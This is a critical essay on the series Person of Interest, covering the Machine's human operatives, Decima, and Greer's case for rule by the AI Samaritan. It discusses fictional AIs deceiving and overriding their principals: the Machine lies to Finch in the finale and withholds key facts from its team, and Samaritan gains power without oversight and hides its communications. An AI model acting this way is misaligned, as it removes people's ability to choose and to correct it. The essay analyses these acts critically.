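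Root recruits Daniel Casey, whose life Reese saved in 2010, by turning up at his house in "RAM" (season 3, March 2014). She sends him to find Greenfield and says only that they are working for "a mutual friend". The third recruit, Daizo, is a Japanese forger whom she saved from the Tokyo police, according to Gizmodo's *Amy Acker Tells Us About The Evolution Of Root*. None of them seems to have known about the Machine when it first helped him, but by "A House Divided" (season 3, May 6, 2014), all three have the yellow boxes that mark people who know about it.

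In that episode they work in Reese's safe house, where they modify the seven servers that will hide the team from Samaritan and discover that a virus Vigilance is carrying will attack the power grid. When the servers are ready, Root gives each man an envelope with a new identity and tells him that his part is over. The hackers, who have refused nothing else, insist on staying. According to the MetaFilter recap, she explains that the Machine has calculated that they will all die if they go on together, but that she might survive alone. They give in, though they can't check the calculation. Greenfield never appears again.

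The Washington team comes from further back. In "Synecdoche" (season 5, June 7, 2016), Reese, Shaw and Fusco go to the capital to protect the president and keep running into people they know. Doux Reviews identifies them for viewers with shorter memories:

- Logan Pierce, a technology billionaire, was the number in "One Percent" (season 2).
- Joey Durban, a former soldier, dates from "Mission Creep", the third episode of the series.
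- Harper Rose first appeared in "Blunt" (season 4).

The three now handle numbers for the Machine, and one of their numbers is Reese. Their explanation makes sense, because it was always odd that the Machine would act only on murders in New York. Flickering Myth noted how closely they resemble the original team, with a clever billionaire, an ex-military man for the physical work and a woman who changes identities as easily as Root.

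The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest says goodbye to the numbers* argues that former numbers are easier to recruit because they know what they are fighting for. They have also seen the results, while Reese had not when Finch first approached him. Harper's case is the most interesting of the three because she had earlier acted on texts from "Thornhill" without knowing who he was, and Person of Interest Wiki now lists her among the people who know about the Machine. Pierce and Durban must know at least that the numbers are reliable and that somebody sends them.

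All six seem to work for the Machine willingly. But it recruits people who have reason to be grateful to it, and a man it rescued from a secret prison may not feel entirely free to refuse. It also built the Washington team without telling the people in New York who had been risking their lives for it.

### God, partner or friend

Root calls the Machine God and Finch "the man who built God", so critics have read her as a believer. The Christian Gamers Guild treats the series as a metaphor for divine guidance. In its reading, Finch resembles Moses, who receives a message and passes it on, while Reese and Shaw act on a prophet's word. Root is one of the rare people God tells exactly what to do at each moment, perhaps like John the Baptist. First Things' *The Machine of the Knowledge of Good and Evil*, published before season 4, also calls her the Machine's prophet but expresses much more unease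 about what she worships. It takes its moral from Finch, who tells an enemy planning a perfect artificial ruler, "I would beware of false idols."

Sandra Miesel disagrees that the answers are religious. In Catholic World Report's *Who watches the watchers?* (2016), she observes that the characters don't pray even when they are certain to die, and that some treat the AIs as gods only because they know no other. She thinks the series deals with serious moral questions through humanist ethics, though she finds natural law in the values Finch taught the Machine. The characters find redemption through one another.

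Miesel's account fits Root's story better. Root uses religious language throughout, but she started worshipping the Machine because she thought it had no human weaknesses, and it turned out to care about people more than she did. A photograph of two of her victims finally shook her. In ".exe", a simulation of a world without the Machine shows Root working for Greer and Samaritan. If the simulation is accurate, she would have been just as devoted to a much worse god, so her faith isn't what made her better.

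Michelle Parke's conference paper, *I AM the Interface*, instead reads Root through posthumanism, the idea that people and technology may merge until the boundary between them stops mattering. The implant makes Root a kind of cyborg. After a gunman working for Samaritan kills her in "The Day the World Went Away" (season 5, May 31, 2016), the Machine adopts her voice and can reproduce her with 99.6% accuracy. In Parke's view, Root and the Machine in many ways become each other, which suggests how a superintelligence might let people transcend death. Root had expected something similar, telling Finch in their last conversation that "as long as the Machine lives, we can never die" (quoted in TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’s Amy Acker on Root’s New Beginning*).

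Root and the Machine are never equal partners, because the Machine always knows the plan and Root seldom does. It can imitate other people besides Root, and it asks Finch before choosing to imitate her. Finch and Shaw still grieve for her, and they know her better than anyone except the Machine.

The reading that friendship changed Root needs less metaphysics. In its review of "Prophets" (season 4, October 21, 2014), The A.V. Club argued that Root had been on her way to becoming a robotic minion, like Samaritan's assassin Martine Rousseau, and that the team's warmth changed her. Before she dies, Root tells Finch that she walked in darkness until he guided her out. TV Obsessive points out that the Machine, speaking to Finch, also credits her change to meeting him and not to its own guidance. The essay also fairly criticizes the show for leaving much of the change off screen, so that Root is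 simply a little less murderous each time she appears.

The Machine changes as well. Root was the first to call it "she", and Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) credits their relationship with giving it a gender and a voice. In "Synecdoche", the Machine tells Finch that it loved Root. He protests that he never taught it to love, and it answers that he taught it to see everyone, and "what is love, if not being seen?" By that definition, it would love Billy Parsons and everyone else it sees on camera just as much as Root.

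The Machine does treat Root differently, though, and this endangers the team. In "return 0", Samaritan's operatives dig up her body, and Samaritan uses her implant to find her friends and send its forces after them. Speaking to Shaw in Root's voice, the Machine admits that it should have had Root cremated but couldn't bring itself to do it.

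## How far the Machine's team can refuse or choose

Root seldom wants to refuse the Machine, so her obedience is poor evidence of whether she could. Finch, Reese and Shaw are harder to lead. Finch spent years limiting what the Machine could do, Reese has never quite trusted it, and Shaw's former employers sent her numbers and lied about where they came from.

### The congressman

"Death Benefit" (season 3, April 15, 2014) starts as an ordinary case. The Machine gives Finch the number of Roger McCourt, an Illinois congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee and can speed up or block a bill. McCourt is a popular critic of government surveillance, and Decima wants Congress to approve Samaritan, so Finch suspects that Decima plans to kill him. Reese fires a few shots near McCourt to qualify him for Secret Service protection, then steals an agent's identity and joins the detail.

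Decima's men are following McCourt, but according to MetaFilter's recap, they have orders to protect him, not to harm him as Finch believes. McCourt got rich in two weeks on insider stock tips, and he admits that Decima supplied them in return for fast-tracking the surveillance law. Only Finch's own team has gone after him, and Reese concludes that if McCourt is a victim, the people threatening his life are "us".

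The Machine never tells the team to kill anyone. It gives them a number, as it always does, and they work out the rest. Finch concedes that it might do so if one death would save an enormous number of people, but he tries the alternatives first. He threatens to report McCourt to the financial regulator, warns him how Decima could abuse the NSA's feeds, and offers him money. McCourt refuses. He thinks a private company is more trustworthy than the government, and he says people want protection without knowing how it works, which Finch himself told Reese in the pilot.

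Reese argues for killing McCourt. He asks Finch whether they wouldn't be sacrificing one life to save many, and what Finch thought the government did with its terrorist numbers all those years. He also says that doing nothing has consequences. He blames the team's failure to act sooner for the death of Joss Carter, a police detective who worked with them and was killed earlier that season by a corrupt officer named Simmons. Shaw says that six months ago she would have shot McCourt already, but she has got used to saving people. She thinks they should trust the Machine now because they have only managed to save people by trusting it.

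Shaw has the better argument, since the Machine has an excellent record of spotting people who are about to be involved in violence. But that record doesn't show that the Machine can tell when a killing is the only way to prevent something worse, because it has never before asked Finch's team to kill anyone.

Finch objects to killing McCourt, but he doesn't claim that the Machine has miscalculated. He says McCourt is a corrupt and opportunistic "pawn", not a terrorist, and that the team protects people and does not assassinate them. Earlier in the episode he calls the Machine a shield, which The A.V. Club contrasted with his fear that Samaritan could be a sword. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* page, he tells the others that if the Machine is now asking for murder, "that's a place I can't go", and he will leave.

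The team disagrees about whether they may kill McCourt, who isn't attacking anyone, because of what others will do with his help. Reese's comparison with the terrorist numbers doesn't settle this, since most of those people were planning attacks themselves, while McCourt is planning to pass a law.

The wiki compares the choice to the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. The novelist Peter Watts, in his essay *Person of Interest* (2015), also called it an "inevitable trolley paradox" for a machine programmed to protect life. But Finch's team has less evidence than the person at the switch, who can see the train. They have only a Social Security number and a theory about what it means. They also can't be sure the killing would work, because a company that has bought one committee chairman can try to buy the next.

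Reese draws his gun and walks into the room where McCourt is sitting. The scene cuts to the police storming the house and finding McCourt motionless on a couch. Viewers learn that Reese let him live only when McCourt later phones Senator Ross Garrison to promise that the law will pass. The team was divided, and the A.V. Club noted that the police raid ended the argument before anyone had settled it. According to TV Tropes, Reese made his decision because he trusts Finch but not the Machine. In Doux Reviews' *We're entering uncharted territory* (2014), the reviewer thought that Shaw had also turned against the killing, until a reader quoted her speech and pointed out that she had taken Reese's side.

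### What the refusal cost

Four weeks later, in "Deus Ex Machina", Samaritan comes online, and Root tells them that any chance of stopping it ended when they spared the congressman. Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina* quotes her as adding, "This was never about winning. It was just about surviving." The Machine had already given up on stopping Samaritan, so Root spent that night installing servers that would hide seven people from it, on a mission that had looked like an attempt to destroy it. She also warns Finch that many people who might have helped them are going to die.

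The critics were mostly reluctant to say who was right. When "Death Benefit" aired, the Doux Reviews writer, who had come to trust the Machine completely, was shocked that it had put out "a hit" on Congressman McCourt. Mark Oshiro of Mark Watches (2017) called the Machine's reasoning clever math and thought Finch's refusal entirely consistent with a project meant to save lives. After the finale, Doux Reviews noted that dozens of innocent people had died because Reese and Shaw did not act, asked whether they should have committed murder, and left the question open. A reader had already wondered whether the scene would have felt the same if McCourt had been an honest man, or a child. The question is fair, because McCourt's corruption makes him easier to dislike but has little to do with how many people his death would save.

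Finch's team seems to have been right to refuse, given what it knew. Root's verdict is persuasive only in hindsight, and it presumably comes from the Machine, which could have told them beforehand. The Machine was talking to Root throughout the episode. Root even told Reese that Finch was about to call him to Washington, but she did not say that this was the last chance to stop Samaritan. The Machine also had Root send Shaw, a former government assassin, to rescue Reese from a gunfight with Decima, which put Shaw in the house when the argument started.

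Other readers of Doux Reviews defended the Machine. One pointed out that if it had wanted McCourt dead, it could have sent Root, who does whatever it asks. Instead it sent his number to the people most likely to argue about it, which fits Finch's insistence that a human should always decide what to do with a number. The case is the best evidence that the Machine respects a refusal, because McCourt was still useful to Decima after the team let him go, yet no one came to kill him.

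### Chess lessons

In "If-Then-Else" (season 4), the team's own lives are at stake. Samaritan has crashed the stock market, and the only remedy is software that someone has to install on servers beneath the stock exchange. io9's *Holy Shit, Person of Interest. That Episode Was My Everything* calls this an obvious trap, but says the team's ethics outweigh its caution. Finch, Reese, Root and Fusco go in and are cornered in a break room by Samaritan's gunmen. Shaw is on a subway train, trying to get an access code from a man who works at the exchange, when another passenger, Gary, who lost everything in the crash, reveals a bomb vest.

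Root asks the Machine for help. While it thinks, flashbacks show Finch teaching it chess in 2003. He sits alone at a board in Battery Park, and it sends him its moves by text message. At first it can't choose a move. Finch explains that there are 72,084 possible games by the second move and 9 million by the third, and the Machine texts him the next figure, 318 billion, before he can say it. He tells it that nobody could predict them all, "even you", but that an early mistake leaves countless ways to recover, so it should relax and play. It moves a pawn to f3, a notoriously weak opening.

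According to SpoilerTV (2015), the practical lesson of the chess games is that the Machine must stop trying to evaluate every option. It learns to look for strong, aggressive moves, especially with the queen, and in the second lesson it sacrifices the queen. By the end it is winning and asks for another game, but Finch says no. In the dialogue transcribed in incidentnormal's *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy*, he explains that chess comes from a brutal age when everyone thought some people were worth more than others. He says he doesn't envy the Machine the decisions it will face, but it must remember that "people are not a thing that you can sacrifice."

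This makes the Machine's problem harder than chess. A chess program normally gives each piece a value to tell good exchanges from bad ones. The Machine has to search hundreds of thousands of plans in a few seconds without treating Fusco as worth less than his teammates.

### Three simulations and an elevator

The episode shows three of the plans, presenting the first as if it were really happening. In option 336,742, Finch and Root go to the server room while Reese and Fusco secure the elevator. Samaritan's men kill Finch and surround the other two. On the train, Shaw shoots Gary before she can get the code, and the police arrest her. Then the clock goes back, and the audience learns that the Machine simulated these events.

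Option 506,738 swaps the pairs, but Shaw again shoots Gary. Fusco uses a dead gunman's radio to mislead Greer, and he and Reese reach the server room, but they can't install the software in time. Reese gets Fusco out of the way and sets off a grenade, killing himself and his attackers. Root calls Shaw to tell her how good they would be together, and Shaw says they might be, someday. Root says that's good enough, and Samaritan's gunmen kill her.

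In option 833,333, all four go together to the server room and then the elevator. The Machine is running out of time, so it replaces their conversation with descriptions of it, such as "Coolly delivered sadistic warning" for Reese. Fusco kisses Root, and when she asks why, he says they are in a simulation. This time Shaw takes Fusco's advice and talks Gary down. The team saves the market, but TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* (2015) puts their average chance of survival at 2.07%. The Machine has no better option, so it sends Root the plan.

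The real attempt goes much the same way, without the kiss. Shaw asks the other passengers how much they have lost, and Gary finds he is not alone. She gets the code and the software works. On the way out, gunmen shoot Reese, who is protecting Finch, and then Root. According to Doux Reviews, the odds on the Machine's screen have dropped to about 1.3% when Shaw arrives with more firepower, and they jump to 20.53% (other accounts give 22.48%). Everyone reaches the elevator, but it won't move until someone presses an override button on the far side of the room. Root tries to stop Shaw from going, but Shaw kisses her, pushes her back inside, and runs to the button and presses it. As the doors close, Martine Rousseau shoots Shaw. She survives as Samaritan's prisoner, though the team doesn't know it.

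In all three plans shown on screen, Shaw stays on the subway, and the Machine never proposes to trade her for the others. Finch had taught it that it could not sacrifice people, but his rule didn't stop people from choosing to sacrifice themselves. The A.V. Club described Shaw's decision to sacrifice herself as a conscious one, made in the heat of the moment. It was also unusually well informed, because she could see the button, the gunmen and her friends for herself.

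It is less clear whether the Machine fully followed his lesson. Doux Reviews argues that it did, because otherwise it would have sacrificed Fusco, "the most replaceable member of the team". Yet the Machine first labels Fusco a "secondary asset" in this episode, which suggests that it did not see him as having equal worth. Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else* explains the failed simulations by the team members' usefulness, since the Machine needs Finch to operate, Root to communicate and Reese to carry out missions. That may be the wiki's own interpretation, and the Machine could value people both for their usefulness and for their own sake. But a few months earlier in the story, it had apparently been willing to sacrifice McCourt.

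Fusco also had the least say of anyone in the building. The others had agreed to follow the Machine, whether or not it told them their odds. Fusco didn't know it existed and couldn't work out whom Root was talking to. He could have walked away from Reese and Finch, but he couldn't have refused the Machine, because nobody had told him it was giving the orders. The Doux Reviews writer thought he deserved better, though she accepted that his ignorance had kept him safe from Samaritan.

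### The wrong roof

In the finale, "return 0", Finch's virus is destroying both AIs, but a copy of Samaritan is trying to escape to a satellite through an antenna on a Manhattan rooftop. Someone has to go to the antenna and send a copy of the Machine after Samaritan's. The Machine warns that whoever does this will die, because Samaritan will fire a missile at the building. Reese is willing to go, but Finch, who has been shot in the stomach, locks him in a bank vault and goes instead.

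Finch, accompanied by the Machine, carries a briefcase to a roof and sees that the antenna there cannot reach the satellite. The Machine admits that it sent him to the wrong building. According to Person of Interest Wiki, it and Reese had agreed always to put Finch first. Reese is on the right roof, across the street, with the real briefcase. The wiki is vague about how he got out of the vault, but the Machine presumably let him out, since TVmaze's *return 0 Recap* describes it opening the vault door for them earlier. Reese tells Finch that he used to want to save the whole world, and that saving one person at a time seemed anticlimactic. In the line that opens Uproxx's *‘Person of Interest’ goes out with a bang with ‘Return 0’*, he says he then realized that "sometimes one life is the right life." He holds off Samaritan's agents until the upload finishes, and the missile kills him.

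The Machine respects Reese's choice. Reese knows about the missile and why the upload matters, and he has wanted to protect Finch for years. Telltale TV read his death as fulfilling what he had sworn to do from the first day. Without the Machine's help, Finch would have made the decision for him, and Reese would have sat in a vault while his friend died for him.

But Finch, like Reese, had chosen to die knowing the same facts, and the Machine defeats his choice by lying to him. He is harder to sympathise with because he had just defeated Reese's choice by locking him in a vault. He could reasonably offer to die, but he had no right to imprison another volunteer to do it. The Machine could have undone that wrong by opening the vault and telling both men where the antenna was. Finch would then probably have gone to the right roof, and the missile might have killed them both.

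Reese was also the practical choice, because the man on the roof had to fight, and Finch was badly wounded and no soldier. The Machine could have given that reason, but it cites the deal instead, under which Finch's life comes first. Reese can decide that Finch's life is worth his own, but the Machine was not supposed to rank them. Finch had tried to train it not to, first with the chess lesson and then with the nightly erasures, and it disobeys him on this to the end.

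The Machine deceives Finch because he would have refused if he had known. Once the deception has succeeded, it stops deceiving him and tries to persuade him to live. It tells him that a person whom even one other person remembers may never really die, and he leaves the roof to get medical help.

### Whether the team is free

Oshiro wrote in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S05E12 – .exe*, before he had seen the finale, that he would remember the series for how much free will matters in it. The Machine's record partly supports him. Northern Lights killed Michael Cole for asking questions, but when Finch's team rejects what may be the Machine's most important request, the Machine responds by finding them new identities.

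A refusal may also affect what the Machine asks for next. Crooks and Liars' *A Machine's Gotta Have A Code* (2015) pointed out that, at the stock exchange, the Machine could have let the market collapse and concentrated on getting the team out, or told them to throw grenades at everyone, including innocent people. But it "knows its humans", some of whom would balk. In this reading, people are in the loop so that they can decide not to kill, and the Machine takes their consciences into account before it gives them a plan. If so, Finch's objections can shape its plans even when he doesn't repeat them.

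The same knowledge could make refusal meaningless. The Machine can predict the team's conversation well enough to summarise it in advance. A planner that good can offer people only what they will accept, as a considerate friend does, or withhold the fact that would make them object, as the Machine does on the roof.

Finch is partly responsible for how little his team knows, because he designed a closed system that leaves its users guessing why they have a number. Reese can usually correct a wrong guess about an ordinary number by following the person for a few days. But he could learn everything about McCourt and still not know what would happen if McCourt lived. By then the design no longer excused the team's ignorance, because the Machine was talking to Root all day.

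The Machine leaves its people only partly free. It lets them refuse without punishing them, but it decides how much they know when they choose. They are freest when they can see the danger for themselves, as Shaw could at the elevator. Finch was least free on the way to the roof, when he was only following directions but thought he was making the most important choice of his life.

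## Decima, the company that puts itself under Samaritan's orders

John Greer, who runs Decima Technologies, wants an AI to make all of people's important decisions, while Finch tries to stop the Machine from making people's decisions for them. During season 3, Greer turns Decima from a firm that steals secrets for clients into one that takes orders from Samaritan. He does this without being recruited or tricked by Samaritan. He puts it together from stolen parts, gets it access to the government's cameras, and then asks it what he should do.

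### A spy firm with a life insurance plan

Decima is based in Shanghai and, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Private Intelligence Agency*, sells stolen American data to China. Finch discovers, however, that the Chinese receive only a small share of the data and that the rest goes to someone he can't identify. In "RAM", as TV Tropes points out, Greer's people kill everyone at a facility of their own client, China's Ministry of State Security, to get a laptop.

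Greer's title is only director of operations, and in the early episodes he reports to superiors whom the series never identifies. They drop out of the story once Samaritan appears. They may have shared his plans or thought Decima was just a data business.

His field agents are easier to understand. In "A House Divided" (season 3, May 6, 2014), Reese and Shaw chase one of them, Otto, onto a roof, and he jumps to his death before they can question him. Root explains that Decima insures its agents' lives, so the family collects if an agent dies in an "accident" but gets nothing if the agent is caught. Even before Decima had an AI to give orders, then, it had agents who would die on instruction for the insurance money, without needing to believe in a cause.

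### The parts and the trial run

Decima first tries to take over the Machine with the virus Kara Stanton releases for Greer. When that fails, it goes after Samaritan, whose code survives on Arthur Claypool's backup tapes in a bank's safe deposit box. In "Aletheia", Finch persuades Claypool to destroy the tapes while Vigilance, the anti-surveillance group, is blowing open the vault. But the bank manager, a Decima agent, has already swapped them. She takes the real tapes to Greer and tells him that everyone believes Samaritan is gone. He kills her, presumably to keep its survival secret.

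A computer that size needs a lot of electricity, so Decima steals six generators that an American company had sent to help rebuild Iraq ("Allegiance", season 3, March 25, 2014). Decima gets the processor through Cyrus Wells, a janitor. To rescue him, Root has to let Decima take the processor.

The last part is the government's surveillance feeds. In "Death Benefit", Greer meets Senator Ross Garrison, who has been involved with Northern Lights since 2008, in a Washington art museum and offers him a system that, unlike the Machine, will do what the government tells it. Garrison later objects that Decima would keep Samaritan and sell the government answers drawn from the government's own data. According to Person of Interest Wiki's summary of "A House Divided", Greer replies that the arrangement gives Washington deniability, because Decima can take the blame if the public finds out.

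To prove what Samaritan can do, Greer asks for New York's feeds for 24 hours and promises to deliver a terrorist. But he has his technician, Virgil, use them to look for Finch. At this stage Samaritan can only watch the feeds and look for matches. Virgil suggests switching on its higher reasoning, but according to Gizmodo, Greer answers that they don't have the hardware, so the people in the room have to do the reasoning. When Samaritan can't find Finch, Virgil proposes searching for the person closest to him, which leads them to Grace Hendricks, his former fiancée, who thinks he is dead. Decima kidnaps her and exchanges her for Finch on a bridge ("Beta", season 3, April 29, 2014). Greer also delivers the terrorist, so Garrison has no reason to suspect that the feeds were used to hunt for Finch.

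### Greer's case for rule by an AI

Greer explains his motives to Finch in "A House Divided", while holding him prisoner in an empty office building. He was a child during the Blitz, and seeing nations at war left him with little affection for them. "The Cold War" (season 4) shows his time at MI6. In 1973, the agency sent him to kill Oleg Luski, a KGB officer in London. Luski shot Greer's partner, then revealed that he secretly worked for MI6 and that Blackwood, the deputy chief who wanted Luski dead, worked for Moscow. Greer let Luski live, killed Blackwood in his office, burned his own personnel file and disappeared.

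Greer's argument is stronger than his methods suggest. He believes that somebody will always rule, and that human rulers can be bought, frightened or flattered, as he learned from his own boss. They also start wars over borders that he expects to disappear before long. An AI has no country, can't be bought, and can look at all the evidence before it decides. Greer says it would act on pure logic, and he wants to live under its rule because he thinks that would be more just.

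When Finch calls it hubris for Greer to think he can control Samaritan, Greer answers that he never intended to. This is also his answer to the objection that whoever controls the AI would be the real ruler. It is the most consistent part of his case, because an AI that obeys corrupt officials only gives them a better weapon. He accuses Finch of hobbling the Machine, and there is some evidence in the series that this didn't make it safe, because the government used the Machine's numbers to run a programme that killed Michael Cole for asking questions.

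Samaritan makes much the same case to the Machine in "The Cold War", where it says people "need structure, lest they wind up destroying themselves." By ".exe", Greer can cite Samaritan's results, which according to TV Tropes include tackling world hunger, reforming schools and making the trains run on time.

Finch replies from his experience with the Machine, which developed abilities he hadn't planned, faster and faster. He limited it because he feared that by the time it went wrong, it would be too late to stop it. It might even have decided that humanity was irrelevant. He also warns Greer against overestimating the power of AI, but Greer says that overestimating it is impossible.

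The strongest part of Finch's reply is his point about being too late. When Greer found out that his superior, Blackwood, was corrupt, he shot him. That is a poor safeguard, but at least Blackwood could be removed. A ruler that watches everyone can find its opponents before they act, and when Finch finally removes Samaritan, he needs a virus that also crashes the global banking system. TV Tropes similarly objects that Greer is replacing thousands of corrupt officials, who can each do limited harm, with a single one whose power has no limit.

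Samaritan isn't impartial either. One of its two mandates is to eliminate threats to itself, and Claypool developed it by keeping the version that fought to survive. Greer knew from Blackwood what people in power will do to protect themselves, so it is strange that he trusted a ruler ordered to protect itself.

Mark Oshiro of Mark Watches argues that Samaritan's day without crime can't justify its rule, because Samaritan manufactured that day, partly by executing people whom no court had convicted. He asks whether it would stop at individuals or start devaluing whole groups. Greer never says what he would do if pure logic led Samaritan to do that, and he couldn't do much, because he has given up control.

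### Vigilance, the opposition that Greer founded

Garrison's colleagues were reluctant to approve another surveillance system, and Greer had been preparing for this since 2010. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 03 E 23* quotes him as saying that "Gods are not easily born" and that he "needed a devil" to create his.

He found one in Peter Brandt, who hoped to go to law school. In 2010, the FBI arrested Peter's brother Jesse on a national security warrant and refused to tell the family what he had done. A prosecutor eventually showed Peter photographs of Jesse with a man named Aziz, whose cousin belonged to a terrorist group. Jesse killed himself in jail. After the funeral, Aziz came to the house and explained that Jesse had been his sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous. The new prosecutor told Peter that innocent people don't kill themselves. As Peter left the building, an unknown sender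 texted to ask whether he wanted to know what had really happened to his brother.

Kidnappers then left Peter in a storage container with a computer. Someone on the other end described a resistance movement called Vigilance, told him he was a leader, and offered him a mask, a phone, money and a new name, Peter Collier. He accepted, and the sender kept messaging him. In 2012, when his group was celebrating the removal of a street camera, the sender told Collier that they needed to do more. He decided they should go after a person, and by 2013 he was killing people.

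Vigilance helps Greer twice. In "Most Likely To...", it leaks the existence of Northern Lights, and the resulting scandal forces the government to close the programme, its only source of relevant numbers. In the last two episodes of season 3, Vigilance blacks out New York, kidnaps Control, Garrison, a presidential adviser named Manuel Rivera, Greer and Finch, and puts them on trial before what Collier thinks is a worldwide audience. Collier shoots Rivera on the stand. Finch confesses to building the Machine because Collier is about to shoot Control too.

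Nobody outside hears him, because Decima has agents inside Rylatech, the company that made the transmission equipment, and has sent the broadcast to a single office and used bots to fake the viewing figures. Decima's men storm the courtroom and take Greer, Collier and Finch to a nearby roof, where Greer tells Collier who recruited him. When the power returns, a bomb that Decima has hidden in the basement goes off, killing police officers, Vigilance members and Hersh, the government assassin, who is trying to defuse it. Jeremy Lambert, Greer's deputy, shoots Collier, and Vigilance gets the blame for the bomb.

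Collier and his followers technically never work for an AI, since Samaritan isn't running when Greer recruits them, but they are the most thoroughly deceived operatives in the series. The clerks who retyped the Machine's memories might not have minded the truth, whereas Collier gives up his name and becomes a murderer to fight surveillance, and the result is more surveillance than he had imagined. Greer didn't have to lie to him about the government, which really had destroyed Jesse on the strength of some photographs, only about who was sending the messages.

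Collier had some reason to be suspicious. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* advises readers not to join hacktivists who take orders from a mysterious stranger while they are all under surveillance. Collier could have refused the original offer, but by the time of the trial he had killed too many people to walk away. Those killings also made the frame-up easy, because nobody needed persuading that Vigilance was dangerous.

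It isn't clear how firmly Greer controlled Vigilance. The group attacked the bank where Samaritan's tapes were, and, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Vigilance*, it tried to seize Cyrus Wells after intercepting a message about Decima's plans for the chip. Greer may have wanted the two organisations to look like enemies; if not, his own creation came close to ruining him. He also took a considerable risk by sitting among the defendants when the man trying them had just shot one. The wiki credits Jonathan Nolan with the idea that Vigilance was Decima's plot. If he had it partway through the season, that would explain why the earlier episodes fit it a little awkwardly.

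### "What are your commands for us?"

After the explosion, Garrison gives Greer the feeds. He knows he is handing them to a private company with an AI, so he isn't an unwitting operative as Collier was. But he is responding to a terrorist attack that the company staged, and he thinks he is getting a system that takes orders.

Decima switches Samaritan on from a headquarters hidden in a psychiatric hospital. Within about a minute, Samaritan classes more than 20 million Americans as deviants. According to TV Tropes, the grounds include aberrant beliefs, pornography and attention deficit disorder. Police and Decima's agents use its information to hunt down the surviving members of Vigilance. Then Samaritan asks Greer, "What are your commands?" He says it is "quite the other way around" and asks what Samaritan's commands are "for us". The season ends with its reply, "Calculating response..."

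In this scene, Samaritan asks for instructions, as Garrison had been told it would. Greer declines to give any, so Samaritan gains power without seizing it. Greer speaks for everyone at Decima without having asked them, and in effect for the government too. Collier, by contrast, had a moment to think about his offer.

Viewers and characters disagree about whether Greer made Samaritan what it became. Gizmodo's reviewer doubted that Claypool would have designed something so censorious, and guessed that Samaritan had built its moral code from what the government and Decima fed it. In ".exe", Finch also says that Greer must have corrupted it. Greer answers that he could neither corrupt nor control Samaritan. He may be sincere, but Decima set a bad moral example when it gave Samaritan, as one of its first jobs, the task of helping to find an innocent woman so that Decima could kidnap her.

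### The network after Decima

Decima stops trading between seasons 3 and 4, so it can no longer take the blame as Greer had promised Garrison it would. Some of the staff stay on, including Zachary, who had led Decima's search for Grace. He becomes a Samaritan agent and remains one until Reese kills him in ".exe".

Samaritan adds many people to this core. Person of Interest Wiki lists asset numbers as high as 1561, which belongs to a man named Barrett. Decima had already worked through shell companies such as Greenglave Strategies, which rented a car for Decima. Samaritan founds technology companies and start-ups on every continent, partly to work its way into society and partly to acquire new algorithms ("Pretenders", season 4, 2014). The engineers at these firms presumably know no more about the owner than the Thornhill Corporation's clerks did.

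The people at the centre of Decima know that they serve Samaritan. The wiki treats Greer as the counterpart of Finch, Lambert of Reese, and Rousseau of Shaw. Like Finch, Greer sits in front of a bank of monitors, but the only technology he operates himself is a mobile phone. Lambert directs work in the field and does much of the talking. Rousseau, the assassin, can receive Samaritan's guidance during a fight, which makes her a match for Root or Shaw. She also kills a receptionist who takes slightly too long to answer a question. TV Tropes blames Samaritan for the killing because it was directing her at the time, but Rousseau fired the shot herself.

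Samaritan gives written orders on a screen, one word at a time. It also speaks to Zachary and others in a heavily distorted male voice, provided by Nolan. Many of its assets are scattered around the world, and in "QSO" (season 5, May 2016) the team learns that Samaritan reaches them by sending pulses through radio interference and devices it has infected. Anyone else listening hears only noise. This hides Samaritan from most of the people around its assets, but it also leaves an asset with nobody to ask if an order seems wrong.

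### Seven people Samaritan can't recognise

Root has already sabotaged Samaritan before Greer speaks to it. At the end of its 24-hour test, she steals the seven servers that will hide the team, and on the night of Collier's trial she and Shaw install them in a Decima data centre in New Jersey. Shaw would prefer to blow the place up, but Root tells her that it is only one of many around the world, so destroying it wouldn't stop Samaritan. The altered servers will at least deceive it.

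Each server makes Samaritan ignore one invented identity. The cameras still record Finch, but Samaritan matches his face to the invented name, finds a complete and dull life, and ignores him. In her closing speech, Root says that in a world where everyone is indexed, "the only way to disappear is to appear." The protection lasts only while the seven live as their invented identities, so Finch and the others have to hold down jobs. Fusco gets no new identity. TV Tropes suggests that Samaritan either doesn't know of his connection to the team or doesn't consider him a threat because he has never heard of the Machine.

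The fault is almost impossible for Samaritan to detect by itself, because every face has a name and a history, and nothing appears to be missing. In season 4, after Samaritan has reconstructed data about Shaw, Greer realises that it is failing to take in information about Finch's team, though he can't tell why. He has met these people, so for the moment he is a better judge of the problem than Samaritan. In "The Devil You Know" (November 2014), he gives the search to Rousseau and a team of agents.

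Once Rousseau finds Shaw, Samaritan can track her too and classes her as a threat. Samaritan needs a person only to identify Shaw and can do the rest itself. The others keep their cover until season 5. In "B.S.O.D.", Samaritan sees Root's profile jump between several identities and can't settle on one even when she says her own name, although it recognises her behaviour. Finch loses his cover in "The Day the World Went Away" after going back to a café where he used to sit with Grace, a place his false identity had no reason to be sentimental about.

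Greer wanted to get human error out of government, but within months he is correcting an error that Samaritan can't see. Blackwood had to be bribed, but a hacker with access to one server room was enough to make Samaritan go wrong. Greer treats the blind spot as a difficulty in finding seven people. He never seems to wonder what else Samaritan might be confidently wrong about, or who would notice its mistakes about people he hasn't met.

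### The sealed room

In ".exe", Samaritan's agents catch Finch inside the NSA's headquarters after he has uploaded the virus but before he has spoken the password that releases it. They bring him to Greer, who makes a last offer to let the Machine rule beside Samaritan. According to TV Tropes, Greer says that Samaritan wants a companion and mourned when it thought it had destroyed the Machine, though it was soon hunting the surviving copy again.

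Finch refuses because of the harm Samaritan has done and is still doing. Greer is also using the conversation to find out whether the Machine has the password. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan*, Finch lets slip that he hasn't shared it. Killing Finch should therefore save Samaritan, so Greer has the room locked with both of them inside while the air drains out. Greer suffocates, but Finch is still alive when the Machine sends him the door code.

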